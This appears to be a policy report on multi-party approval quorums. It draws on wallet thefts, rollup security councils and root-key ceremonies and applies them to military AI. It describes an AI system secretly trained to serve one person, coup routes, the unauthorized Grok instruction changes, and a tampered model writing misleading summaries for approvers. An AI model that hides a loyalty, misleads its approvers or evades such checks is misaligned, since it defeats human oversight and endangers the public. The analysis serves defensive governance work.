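All three schemes have an effective threshold of one, but some are harder to attack than others. The thief got into Sky Mavis by deceiving one employee, while corrupting the root key's operator would require several people to act on camera. An audit should therefore name the dependencies in the smallest set as well as count them.

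### The Nakamoto coefficient

Cryptocurrency analysts have a similar measure. In *Quantifying Decentralization*, Srinivasan and Lee divide a blockchain into subsystems, such as its miners, its developers and the exchanges that trade its currency. The Nakamoto coefficient of each subsystem is the smallest number of entities that together hold 51 percent of it. The whole blockchain's score is the lowest coefficient among its essential subsystems.

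Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored one on data from July 2017, because most computers on each network ran the same program. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledged that the score depends on which subsystems are considered essential. Leaving out software would raise it, but counting countries with substantial mining would bring Bitcoin back to one, since more than half its mining took place in China.

Analyzing each subsystem separately can also miss an attack that combines them. Suppose three keys in a 5-of-9 scheme share an employer, two others share a cloud account, and the keys have nothing else in common. To get five keys, an attacker using only employers must corrupt three of them, and an attacker using only cloud accounts must break into four. An attacker who corrupts the shared employer and breaks into the shared account gets five keys with two compromises.

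Harding objects in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure* that much of the data is self-reported. Miners choose which name to put in a block, for example, and a computer can report a false software version. He adds that a miner with less than half the computing power can sometimes reverse payments at a cost, which a count based on majorities leaves out.

Private coordination among the entities the coefficient counts is a good reason to distrust a high score. *Sybil Defense* (2023), a blog post, dismisses the coefficient as useless because these entities are known to coordinate, but an auditor who knows about the coordination can list it as a dependency and count the entities as one. A low score is still informative, since coordination can only make control more concentrated.

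### L2BEAT's rules for security councils

A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. Many rollups have a security council, a group that can replace the rollup's code in an emergency. L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, requires these councils to have a degree of independence for its better grades.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a rollup's council to have at least eight members and a threshold of at least 75 percent for the rollup to reach Stage 1, the middle of three grades. If several addresses belong to one entity, L2BEAT counts them as one and recalculates the threshold as the fewest entities that can supply the required signatures. The council must also disclose its members' identities or pseudonyms, and the members should be diverse, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions.

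Suppose a council needs nine of twelve signatures, or 75 percent, and one company holds four of the seats. L2BEAT would count nine entities. The company and five others could supply nine signatures, so the effective threshold is six of nine, or 67 percent.

Base, a rollup with Coinbase on its council, lists a further condition for Stage 1, that enough council members come from outside the rollup's main operator to block a quorum. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, gives the same condition, which requires at least three outsiders in a 6-of-8 council. He calculates that if each member independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that six or more of the eight fail is about 0.000023. But he warns that members are not independent in reality, since they could collude or fall to the same threat or hack, and he calls the rule about outsiders "far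 from perfect". A one in a thousand chance of a common cause making six members fail together would be more than 40 times the risk he calculated.

Celo's documentation proposes to meet the condition with two 6-of-8 groups that must both approve. One belongs to the company cLabs, and the other consists of outside organizations and individuals. An approval takes twelve signatures, but if cLabs controls its own group, only seven parties have to agree, namely cLabs and six outsiders.

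An auditor also has to compare every way of exercising the same power. Arbitrum, another rollup, had two thresholds for the same twelve council members. Seven could approve a delayed upgrade, and a larger number was supposed to be able to stop a malicious one. According to a proposal published on Goverland, once seven members agreed, too few were left to stop them, so the system was only as secure as a seven-of-twelve threshold.

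### Checking who holds the keys

*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) describes a check for bridges that comes closer to the full method. It examines whether the parties that verify a bridge's messages share an organization, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the program that reads the other blockchain. The bridge's score depends on the worst of these four factors. A bridge gets the top score only if its verifiers differ in all four, and the lowest if most of them share two or more. The check does not count separate addresses as evidence of independence.

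Their catalogue of bridge thefts includes 11 cases, with losses of about $1.1 billion, in which attackers obtained enough keys for a quorum. Force Bridge required three of four signatures in 2025, but one company ran all four signers. That same year, ten of the twelve keys to the Shibarium bridge were in one cloud account. According to AFX Trade's own post-mortem, cited by Ahmadvand and colleagues, the company ran all seven validators and one internal system had administrative access to all of them, so its 5-of-7 scheme had an effective threshold of one. Early reports had left open whether the thief had broken into several organizations.

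It is less clear how much of this an outsider could have seen in advance. Ahmadvand and colleagues studied 29 incidents caused by the way a bridge was set up or run, and say that ledger data would have exposed a fatal weakness in 21 of them beforehand. However, their appendix cites ledger observations for only 11. For Ronin, it relies on documents about Sky Mavis's keys and the unrevoked permission, and an outsider could not have learned of either from the nine addresses. The study also had no comparison group of bridges that escaped attack, so it cannot show how well a poor score predicts a theft.

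Two broader studies of multisignature wallets face the same obstacle, because their data identify keys and addresses, and one person may control several of either. *BlockSci* (2017) explains that Bitcoin's ledger can reveal a wallet's m-of-n rule and changes to it. If the old and new versions share some keys, control has probably changed only in part. *Wallet Contracts on Ethereum* (2020) found 13,370 copies of one popular multisignature wallet, created by 1,277 addresses. One address created 3,505 of them, but it was a program, and such programs often create wallets for many users.

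The ledger can also make control look more concentrated than it is. When Ahmadvand and colleagues sent their findings to the teams behind 37 tokens, the most common objection was that several holders controlled an account that showed only a single key on the ledger. The ledger data could not confirm or refute this.

### The root operator's rules

PTI avoids this problem because it chooses the keyholders itself and knows that they come from separate outside organizations. Under IANA's 2025 policy, PTI must also divide temporary shares among several people when moving them between the two sites, so that no single courier can reassemble the key.

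PTI's yearly inventory of recovery shares protects against gradual losses. The policy requires a recovery procedure once two of the seven shares are permanently lost; losing three would make the backups unreadable. Optimism, another rollup, has a comparable safeguard, a program described by Lewellen that lets inactive council members be removed while keeping the approval threshold at 75 percent.

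Both checks are better at showing that a share is available than that its holder is independent. A holder who proves possession of a share may still have copied it or agreed to use it on someone else's instructions.

### What an audit can miss

OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* warns that identity checks cannot establish whether members act on their own behalf. A member with a genuine passport could still be a proxy for someone else. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that sits on the council, recommends allowing at most three pseudonymous members. The council has twelve members and needs nine signatures, so four members can block a decision by refusing to sign. If one person secretly held all three pseudonymous seats, that person could not block a decision alone, but seven people could provide the nine signatures.

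OpenZeppelin also recommends letting organizations hold seats, with up to three staff members who can each sign alone. This helps a council respond quickly, but gives an attacker three people to target for one signature. If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, the seat has about a 14 percent chance. An audit that counts organizations would not show this added risk.

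A member who is independent on the day of the audit can later face a bribe, a threat or a court order. Spreading members across countries reduces the risk that one government can compel a quorum. L2BEAT considered this when it voted for members of Arbitrum's council (*Security Council Elections*). Auditors can list the governments with formal power over a member, but they cannot rule out a threat to the member's family.

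An attacker may be able to steal funds just by pressuring keyholders to do nothing. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how this could have happened at Optimism in 2024. The foundation behind the rollup could have submitted a false record of who owned what, which would have taken effect after seven days unless ten of the thirteen council members reversed it. Bribing four members to stay silent would have left only nine. Where a quorum exists to stop a harmful act, the auditor therefore has to treat the smallest blocking set as a route to misuse as well as to lockout.

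Auditors need the members' names to check whether any share an employer, but OpenZeppelin notes that the staff of a publicly known member become targets for deception. Harding would prefer miners to be anonymous for a similar reason, even though anonymity makes their independence harder to measure.

Auditors may have ties to the councils they assess. L2BEAT grades rollups partly on their security councils. It has also served on Optimism's council, according to its *Security Council Self-Nomination*, and Celo's documentation lists it as a member of Celo's. This doesn't show that its grades are biased, but anyone auditing several councils should check whether the same organization sits on more than one.

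A quorum can depend on people and resources that its list of signers doesn't show. Lido, a service that manages deposited ether, publishes a guide to finding "shadow owners", who have power over a multisignature wallet but do not appear in its public list of signers. Keyholders may also lack the resources to do their job. At the rollup Starknet, three of twelve council members could take over if the usual operator stopped producing updates. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* questions whether they could do so in time, because the work requires substantial computing infrastructure as well as keys.

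Adding a dependency to the list can lower the effective threshold or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it, so any published figure is an upper limit. In January 2022, an auditor who listed only the companies behind Ronin's keys would have counted two, because Sky Mavis held four keys and needed one more for a quorum. The correct count was one, but an auditor could have found this only by also asking about permissions left over from the previous autumn.

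## Who must approve the commands given to government AI today?

The main public rules on artificial intelligence in US defence do not require several people to approve a command to an AI system. The closest rule is a Pentagon directive that requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The directive covers approval of the weapon itself, and later orders go through the ordinary chain of command.

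A quorum could control more than orders. It could also control a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which let anyone with a copy and enough computers run it. Other things a quorum could control are the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before every task and the tools the operator connects it to, such as databases or weapons.

| Act | What someone who controlled it alone could do |
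|---|---|
| access to model weights | copy the model and run it outside the operator's controls |
| changes to training or standing instructions | make the system favour one person in every later task |
| grants of tools and permissions | connect the system to weapons, payments or personnel files |
| single high-consequence commands | order a strike or shut down a network |
| removal of safeguards | make the system accept requests it used to refuse |

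An approval rule for one kind of command doesn't protect the others. If five people must approve every strike but one engineer can rewrite the system's standing instructions, the engineer may be able to tell the system to stop requiring their approval.

### Three approvals for an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Before it is fielded, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Each stage is therefore a 3-of-3 scheme, in which any one official can stop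 the weapon.

The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023. The waiver keeps an absent or obstructive official from holding up a weapon in wartime, but it lets one person do what normally takes three.

The directive exempts certain defensive systems from the review, along with semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that the military fields as semi-autonomous are capable of acting autonomously, and only policy prevents that use. Using such a weapon autonomously would require no new hardware, so the three officials would review the change only if someone treated it as a new weapon.

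Outsiders can't tell how often the officials have approved or refused a proposed weapon. Breaking Defense inferred from one official statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver, but it found later statements more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026.

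Once a weapon is in service, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, this does not mean that a human must authorize each attack, although people often read it that way. The paper quotes an Army colonel who made that claim in 2021 while working on the military's defences against drones, and states that he was "simply wrong".

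The directive partly addresses blind signing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, who must be taught what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. Bybit's executives had no such interface when they approved a block of code on their hardware wallets.

### From approving an action to monitoring it

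In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, humans currently initiate actions, but the doctrine envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

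The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But a change from approval to monitoring would matter to any quorum. An action that needs approval can't happen until someone agrees, while one that is only monitored goes ahead unless someone objects in time, even if the monitor was simply distracted.

The doctrine justifies the change by predicting that the pace of war and adversaries' own AI may require completely autonomous systems. The need for speed is a strong objection to requiring several approvals for an action like intercepting a missile. It is a much weaker objection to requiring them for changes to a model's training or permissions, which rarely have to happen within seconds.

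Monitoring also needs people to do it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage such monitoring.

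The survey covered a small sample of ten projects, some at an early stage. It is better evidence of how binding the tenets are. The Pentagon set them out in a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that a memo is not a department instruction. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. A multi-person rule issued by memo could have the same problems.

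### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomous weapons directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would limit them if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

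The Pentagon must also now review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review can keep the rules up to date with the technology, but it also gives the department a regular opportunity to weaken the three approvals, which it can do without Congress because they are its own policy.

The public text of NSPM-11 does not require several people to approve what an AI system does or what is done to it. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and describes public trust in the military as resting on an unbroken chain of command. In such a chain, one authorized superior can issue an order without first getting subordinates' agreement, though subordinates may refuse an unlawful order.

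The memorandum does require agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. It does not specify which official must approve a change, or require more than one to do so. The requirement protects the government from its suppliers, but a quorum of approving officials would also protect it from a single official acting alone.

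Other documents might contain the multi-person requirement that NSPM-11 lacks. Trump ordered a classified annex, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and baseline security practices for AI. The security practices would be a natural place for rules on access to weights. The public cannot rule out a multi-person requirement in the annex, but outsiders would have no way to notice a breach of a secret rule, whereas they could notice one in the filmed ceremonies at which PTI uses the root key.

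Rules for tools and permissions also don't specify how many people must approve. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams developing proprietary software may use only AI services that the department has formally authorized and whose use designated officials can audit, and they must record which models and versions they used. The report mentions no minimum number of reviewers, and the rules it describes cover software that AI helps to write rather than the orders people give to AI.

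### Who may remove a safeguard?

Until 2026, a developer could in practice act as a second approver, because a model that refused some requests limited what one official could do. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how the Pentagon set out to end this. On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

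NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Under the memorandum, no commercial entity may be able to prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. This requirement does not give the assistants a vote on the exception.

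Both sides have a case. A company that can switch off a military system in wartime could lock the military out of it, and nobody elected the company's executives. But if officials can order every safeguard removed on their own authority, the only check left is their view of what is lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights and civil liberties as "lip service."

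A threshold scheme could ease this conflict. If a supplier held one key in a 3-of-5 scheme, it couldn't prevent use on its own, because any three of the other four keyholders could act without it. In a 3-of-3 scheme, the supplier could prevent use by withholding its key, which would contradict the memorandum.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules in June 2026 as part of its annual defence bill. They largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced. According to Liang, the committee's text would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets.

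These provisions would help one responsible person keep control and would give investigators better evidence. As Liang describes them, they don't require a second person to approve a command. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

Neither version was law by mid-November. The House passed its bill by four votes in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes one by then.

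### One president, two launch officers

The best-known two-person rule in the US military covers nuclear weapons. The president alone can order their use, and two officers in a missile launch centre must then check that the order is authentic and act together to carry it out. The rule stops a lone officer from firing a missile, but it does not give the officers a say in whether the president's decision is wise.

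The rules on AI aim to keep people in this sequence. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. In October 2024, a Biden administration framework also barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to those decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum from the same month and rescinded its associated guidance. That guidance appears to include the framework. As a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11 cannot repeal the act of Congress.

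The Senate committee's bill would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, so AI could still shape the options a human chooses from.

The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to human control of nuclear decisions, and President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the principle in November 2024. These commitments rule out a decision by AI alone, but they don't require more than one human to decide.

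### A two-person rule in European law

Some AI systems identify people at a distance, for example by picking a face out of a crowd. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act forbids anyone to act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The rule's duties for such systems have not yet taken effect. The Act excludes military and national security uses, and lawmakers can drop the second check for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate. The rule also applies only after the system has produced an answer, so an official can ask the system to search for someone without anyone else's agreement, but needs two confirmations before acting on the result.

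### What developers require of their own staff

AI companies have been more specific about who must approve access to model weights. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar rule for its research environment, where several parties had to approve access to storage containing weights.

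Such rules make theft harder for an intruder who has taken over one employee's account. They are weaker against insiders, and Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop sophisticated ones. Both companies also choose their own approvers, so senior leaders could give all of them the same order. The rules don't cover ordinary commands either, because an employee can send requests to a running model without access to its weights.

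One change to a chatbot's standing instructions can affect every user. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's standing instructions without authorization and had circumvented the company's review process. The company already had a review rule, but its systems accepted a change that had not passed review. xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

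### Why some researchers want more than one approver

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Plotters who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would not need their consent. In Moscow in August 1991, by contrast, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

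Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen, and each calls for control over a different act.

| Route to a coup | What a quorum would have to control |
|---|---|
| AI systems openly obey the head of a government, army or company | commands and standing instructions |
| someone secretly trains AI systems to serve one person | training, before deployment |
| a few people have sole access to the most capable systems | weights, tools and permissions |

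The second route is the hardest for a quorum to block, because a system with a hidden loyalty may pursue another purpose even if its keyholders approve only proper commands. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models for secret loyalties. They also propose stronger security at developers, sharing access to powerful systems among more institutions, and rules against AI helping with coups.

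The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace much of the human workforce that a coup needs. Someone whose AI can only draft plans still needs soldiers. The argument may also overrate how much the need for many participants protected against coups in the past. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. On this view, plotters have often needed to look unstoppable more than they needed willing supporters. AI would still remove the uncertainty that makes plotters hesitate, because machines under one person's command would obey regardless of who was winning.

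Another objection is that requiring other officials to approve the president's military orders could conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, and would let unelected officials obstruct an elected president. This objection is strongest for battlefield commands. It is weaker for a rule that two offices must approve a change to a model's training, since agencies already require several officials to sign off on purchases and weapons.

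### Hardware that obeys only a quorum

A written rule works only if the people who run the computers follow it, so some researchers want the hardware to enforce it. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple (2025) propose one design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second processor would monitor how an AI chip is used and enforce agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open source so that people who distrust one another could inspect it.

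The parties could also change the rules later. If the design used a quorum, changing the rules would work much like a multisignature wallet. The manufacturer would build the parties' public keys and the threshold into the second processor, which would load new rules only if enough keyholders had signed them. New rules could, for instance, let the chip run a different model.

Hardware of this kind can check whether a set of weights or a list of permissions has enough signatures, because these are fixed data. It would have more trouble recognizing a dangerous command, since the chip processes requests for a coup plan and a history essay with the same kinds of arithmetic. Software above the chip would have to tell them apart, and someone would have to guard that software too.

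The chip maker Nvidia opposes building outside control into its products. In an August 2025 post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors in chips would create vulnerabilities that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but the technical concern is fair because one flaw in the second processor could affect every chip that contains it. However, Reber mainly objected to secret or single-party control, and a published design that requires a quorum would avoid both.

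The choice of keyholders would be harder to settle. An international agreement might give keys to several governments so that none could change the rules alone. But if foreign keyholders could together block a change the US military wanted, an adversary among them might help prevent the use of an American system, a risk that NSPM-11 tells agencies to rule out. A purely domestic quorum would avoid that risk, though its members might all owe their jobs to the same president.

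## Which lessons carry over to government AI, and which do not?

A hypothetical military AI system assigns armed drones to targets and asks a commander to confirm each strike. Its standing instructions, about 3,000 words long, cover whose orders to follow, which targets to refuse and when to ask a human. By law, four of seven officials must approve any change to them. Three of the officials work in the defence ministry. The others come from the justice ministry, the foreign ministry, the office of the military's inspector general and a committee of the legislature. There appears to be no public example of a government running such a scheme.

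Each official signs with a private key on a card. Anyone misusing the system would need four keys, and losing four would lock the officials out. If the officials in each office act together, two offices are enough to authorize an action, because the defence ministry needs only one other office to join it.

Suppose a drafter proposes adding this sentence: "In an emergency, give priority to orders from the president's designated representative." The drafter explains that two headquarters have been sending conflicting orders and the system needs a rule for which to follow. The sentence would provide that rule, but it might also let one presidential appointee order strikes without a commander's confirmation.

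### The server that counts the approvals

Many independent computers check a wallet's signatures before any cryptocurrency moves. In the example, though, the defence ministry would probably run the servers itself, and an administrator who can load new instructions directly doesn't need the officials' approval.

The company xAI had this problem with its chatbot, Grok, before the unauthorized change of May 2025. That February, an employee changed Grok's standing instructions "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to cofounder Igor Babuschkin (Fortune, 2025).

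Government agencies also neglect rules of this kind, even when they have strong reason to enforce them. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency's director required a second person's approval for access to sensitive information. Five years later, the agency had still not properly applied two-person controls to its data centers and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

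In the example, every machine that runs the model should therefore check the signatures itself and refuse to load a text that has fewer than four. The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends placing such a check outside the AI model, where an adversary's arguments can't affect it, and anchoring it in hardware. If the model counted the approvals itself, it might accept a forged message that four officials had signed.

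Whoever can update the checking program can still remove the check, as Ronin's 2024 upgrade did by accident. Updates should therefore need the same four signatures. Before each update takes effect, someone from outside the ministry should try to load a text with only three signatures. The test takes minutes and would catch a mistake like Ronin's.

The quorum must also approve edits to other files that can change the system's behaviour. If the system's standing instructions are to follow "current targeting guidance", whoever edits that guidance can redirect the drones without asking any of the seven.

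### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Officials travel and fall ill, so the law would probably let them appoint deputies. For example, in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defense and the attorney general, or their designees, should have to certify a president's order to use nuclear weapons first.

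Deputies make a lockout less likely, but they give an attacker more people to target. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of compromising each of the seven officials. The chance of compromising at least four is about 0.02 percent. If each official also has an equally vulnerable deputy, the chance of capturing any given seat rises to 9.75 percent, and the chance of capturing at least four rises to about 0.25 percent, roughly thirteen times as high as without deputies.

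A deputy from the wrong office does more damage. Suppose the justice ministry's official goes on leave, lets a colleague in the defence ministry sign for her, and forgets to cancel the permission. The defence ministry can now produce four approvals by itself, so the effective threshold is one ministry. Sky Mavis got its fifth signature the same way.

The ministry could reduce this risk by making each delegation cover one named proposal and expire within days. The checking program should enforce the expiry so that nobody has to remember to cancel the delegation. It should also reject a deputy from any office that already has a seat.

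### What the approvers read

Bybit's executives signed a request that their devices could not display in plain language. The officials in the example have an advantage because standing instructions are already written in plain language. Each official can read the whole new text, with the changes marked, in about 15 minutes and then sign a hash of that exact text.

Busy officials may prefer to read a summary, which an AI system could write. If the summary is only that the new sentence "clarifies which headquarters has priority", all seven officials might approve it in good faith. The system whose instructions are about to change is a particularly poor choice for writing the summary, because anyone who had already tampered with it could make it leave out the dangerous part. A different system would avoid that problem, but if all seven officials relied on its summary, one omission could still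 mislead them all.

Even officials who read every word of an instruction might misjudge its effect. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The complaints don't measure how far Grok's answers moved, but they illustrate how one short instruction could affect answers on many subjects.

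The officials therefore need test results as well as the text. Testers could run the system through several hundred situations under both the old and new instructions and report every decision that differed. In the example, some situations should include an emergency and an order from a presidential representative. The testers must use the exact text that the officials will sign, because Radiant's developers simulated a harmless request but signed a different one.

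A quorum counts only approvals, so objections have no effect. If each of the seven officials has an independent 50 percent chance of overlooking the danger in the new sentence, the chance that at least four overlook it and approve is also 50 percent. If any official who spots a problem can instead delay the count for a day and explain the problem to the others, the danger goes unmentioned only when all seven overlook it, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. The others might still approve, but they would know about the danger.

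BTW Media, a trade publication, notes in an article on root key ceremonies that dividing the ability to act among several people does not guarantee that any of them will judge whether the action is wise. It recommends that at least one person have the evidence, competence and protection from retaliation to challenge a change.

**Tools.** The officials also need software to display the text and check its hash. If at least four use the same program, one fault can mislead a quorum, as happened with Liquid's servers. Dividing the seven officials three, two and two among three separately written programs would prevent this, because no program would have four users. If one program stopped working, at least four officials could still sign. An AI model that the officials consult for advice is also a shared dependency.

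### How soon would anyone notice misuse?

When a thief moves bitcoin or ether, a public ledger records it, yet Sky Mavis still took six days to notice the Ronin theft. Tampering in the drone example could be harder to notice because nothing would go missing. The system would continue to assign drones, and the first sign might be a strike that nobody could explain.

Outsiders caught xAI's February 2025 change because anyone could read Grok's instructions. According to Fortune, several users on X pointed out the new line, and Grok's altered behaviour was temporary. Newsday reports that after the May incident, xAI began publishing the instructions on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

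A military could not publish its AI's instructions without telling an enemy how to exploit them, but it could give an inspector their hashes. Once a minute, each machine would report the hash of the instructions it was running to a computer in the inspector general's office, which would compare it with the hashes of approved instructions. The inspector would learn of unapproved instructions almost at once. Like the signature check, the report would have to come from hardware that the ministry's administrators could not alter.

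Hashes would not help if four officials approved a harmful text. Someone would then have to examine what the system did, which is difficult when both its decisions and its reasoning are hard to inspect. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks on this combination of government secrecy and AI opacity, which she calls a "double black box".

People outside government could provide some warning. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes an oversight body for a company that supplies AI to governments. Once a year, the body would tell all of the company's AI employees how often leadership had overruled its findings that the company was breaking its standards. A yearly count would come too late to stop any single decision, but it would make repeated overruling harder to hide.

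### When four officials cannot be reached

If each official is unreachable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than four are available about 0.3 percent of the time. If a change needs approval within minutes and each official has a 30 percent chance of being unreachable, that figure rises to about 13 percent. An attack on the capital could make several officials unreachable at once, so figures that assume independence are most misleading in the emergencies when the system is most needed.

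A lockout would do less harm with government AI than in the wallet cases, because the system would keep working under its old instructions, whereas Parity's users could do nothing with their money. A lockout becomes dangerous when the old instructions turn out to be faulty, for example if the system mistakes a new type of ambulance for a military vehicle.

A narrow fallback could handle this by letting any two officials from different offices restore an earlier approved text or add to the list of targets that the system must refuse. Their change would lapse after 72 hours unless four officials confirmed it. Someone who captured the fallback could not direct the drones at new targets, but could make the system refuse legitimate ones, which might be disastrous during an invasion. The time limit reduces this risk but does not remove it.

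Someone who wants a change has a reason to claim that nobody can be found to approve it. In the example, the inspector general's office should therefore try to contact all seven through two separate channels and record each attempt. BTW Media similarly advises that whoever caused an incident should not be the only one to decide whether it justifies emergency powers. It adds that the rules should state in advance which steps can be shortened in an emergency, which can never be waived, and when an independent review begins.

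Officials should also practise the fallback with faults the organizers have planned, such as a card that doesn't work or a hash that doesn't match. If they rehearse only smooth approvals, they won't learn whether they would stop when something is wrong.

### How close is the evidence?

The xAI and NSA cases are the closest evidence for these rules. Most of the other rules are based on evidence from wallets and root key ceremonies, which applies to a military AI system only by analogy.

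| Rule in the example | Best evidence | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| machines enforce the count | rules circumvented at xAI and neglected at the NSA | a chatbot, and access to rooms and files |
| delegations expire | the permission left open at Ronin | servers signed there, not officials |
| approvers see the exact text | false screens at Bybit and Radiant | prose can have effects that nobody foresees |
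| approvers use different tools | one software flaw at Liquid | no recorded theft tested this remedy by design |
| an outsider monitors changes | users' discovery of the Grok change | Grok's instructions were public |
| a narrow fallback | PTI's ceremony of April 2020 | staff had weeks to prepare and no enemy |

The evidence shows more about weaknesses than about how well remedies would work. Ronin's unrevoked permission shows that an old delegation can defeat a quorum. We can't infer from it how often officials' delegations would do so, or whether expiry dates would keep determined people from finding another way.

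### Signed words can change their meaning

Unlike a signature on a bitcoin payment, which fixes the amount and the recipient, a signature on standing instructions fixes only their wording. The sentence in the example leaves unclear what counts as an emergency and who decides when one has begun. Four officials might each interpret it differently, and the system might act on an interpretation that none of them had in mind.

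People face the same problem with written orders, but a commander given an ambiguous order can ask what it means, and other commanders may read it differently. Many copies of one model are likely to interpret such an order similarly, so a misreading could affect the whole force at once.

The meaning of the instructions can also change after the officials have signed them. If engineers replace the model with a newer one, the same 3,000 words may produce different decisions. Even the same model may answer the same request differently at different times. The approval should therefore cover a single package that includes the instructions, the weights and the list of tools the model can use. Changing any part would require four new signatures. This would prevent substitutions without the officials' knowledge, but they would also have to sign off on every routine upgrade.

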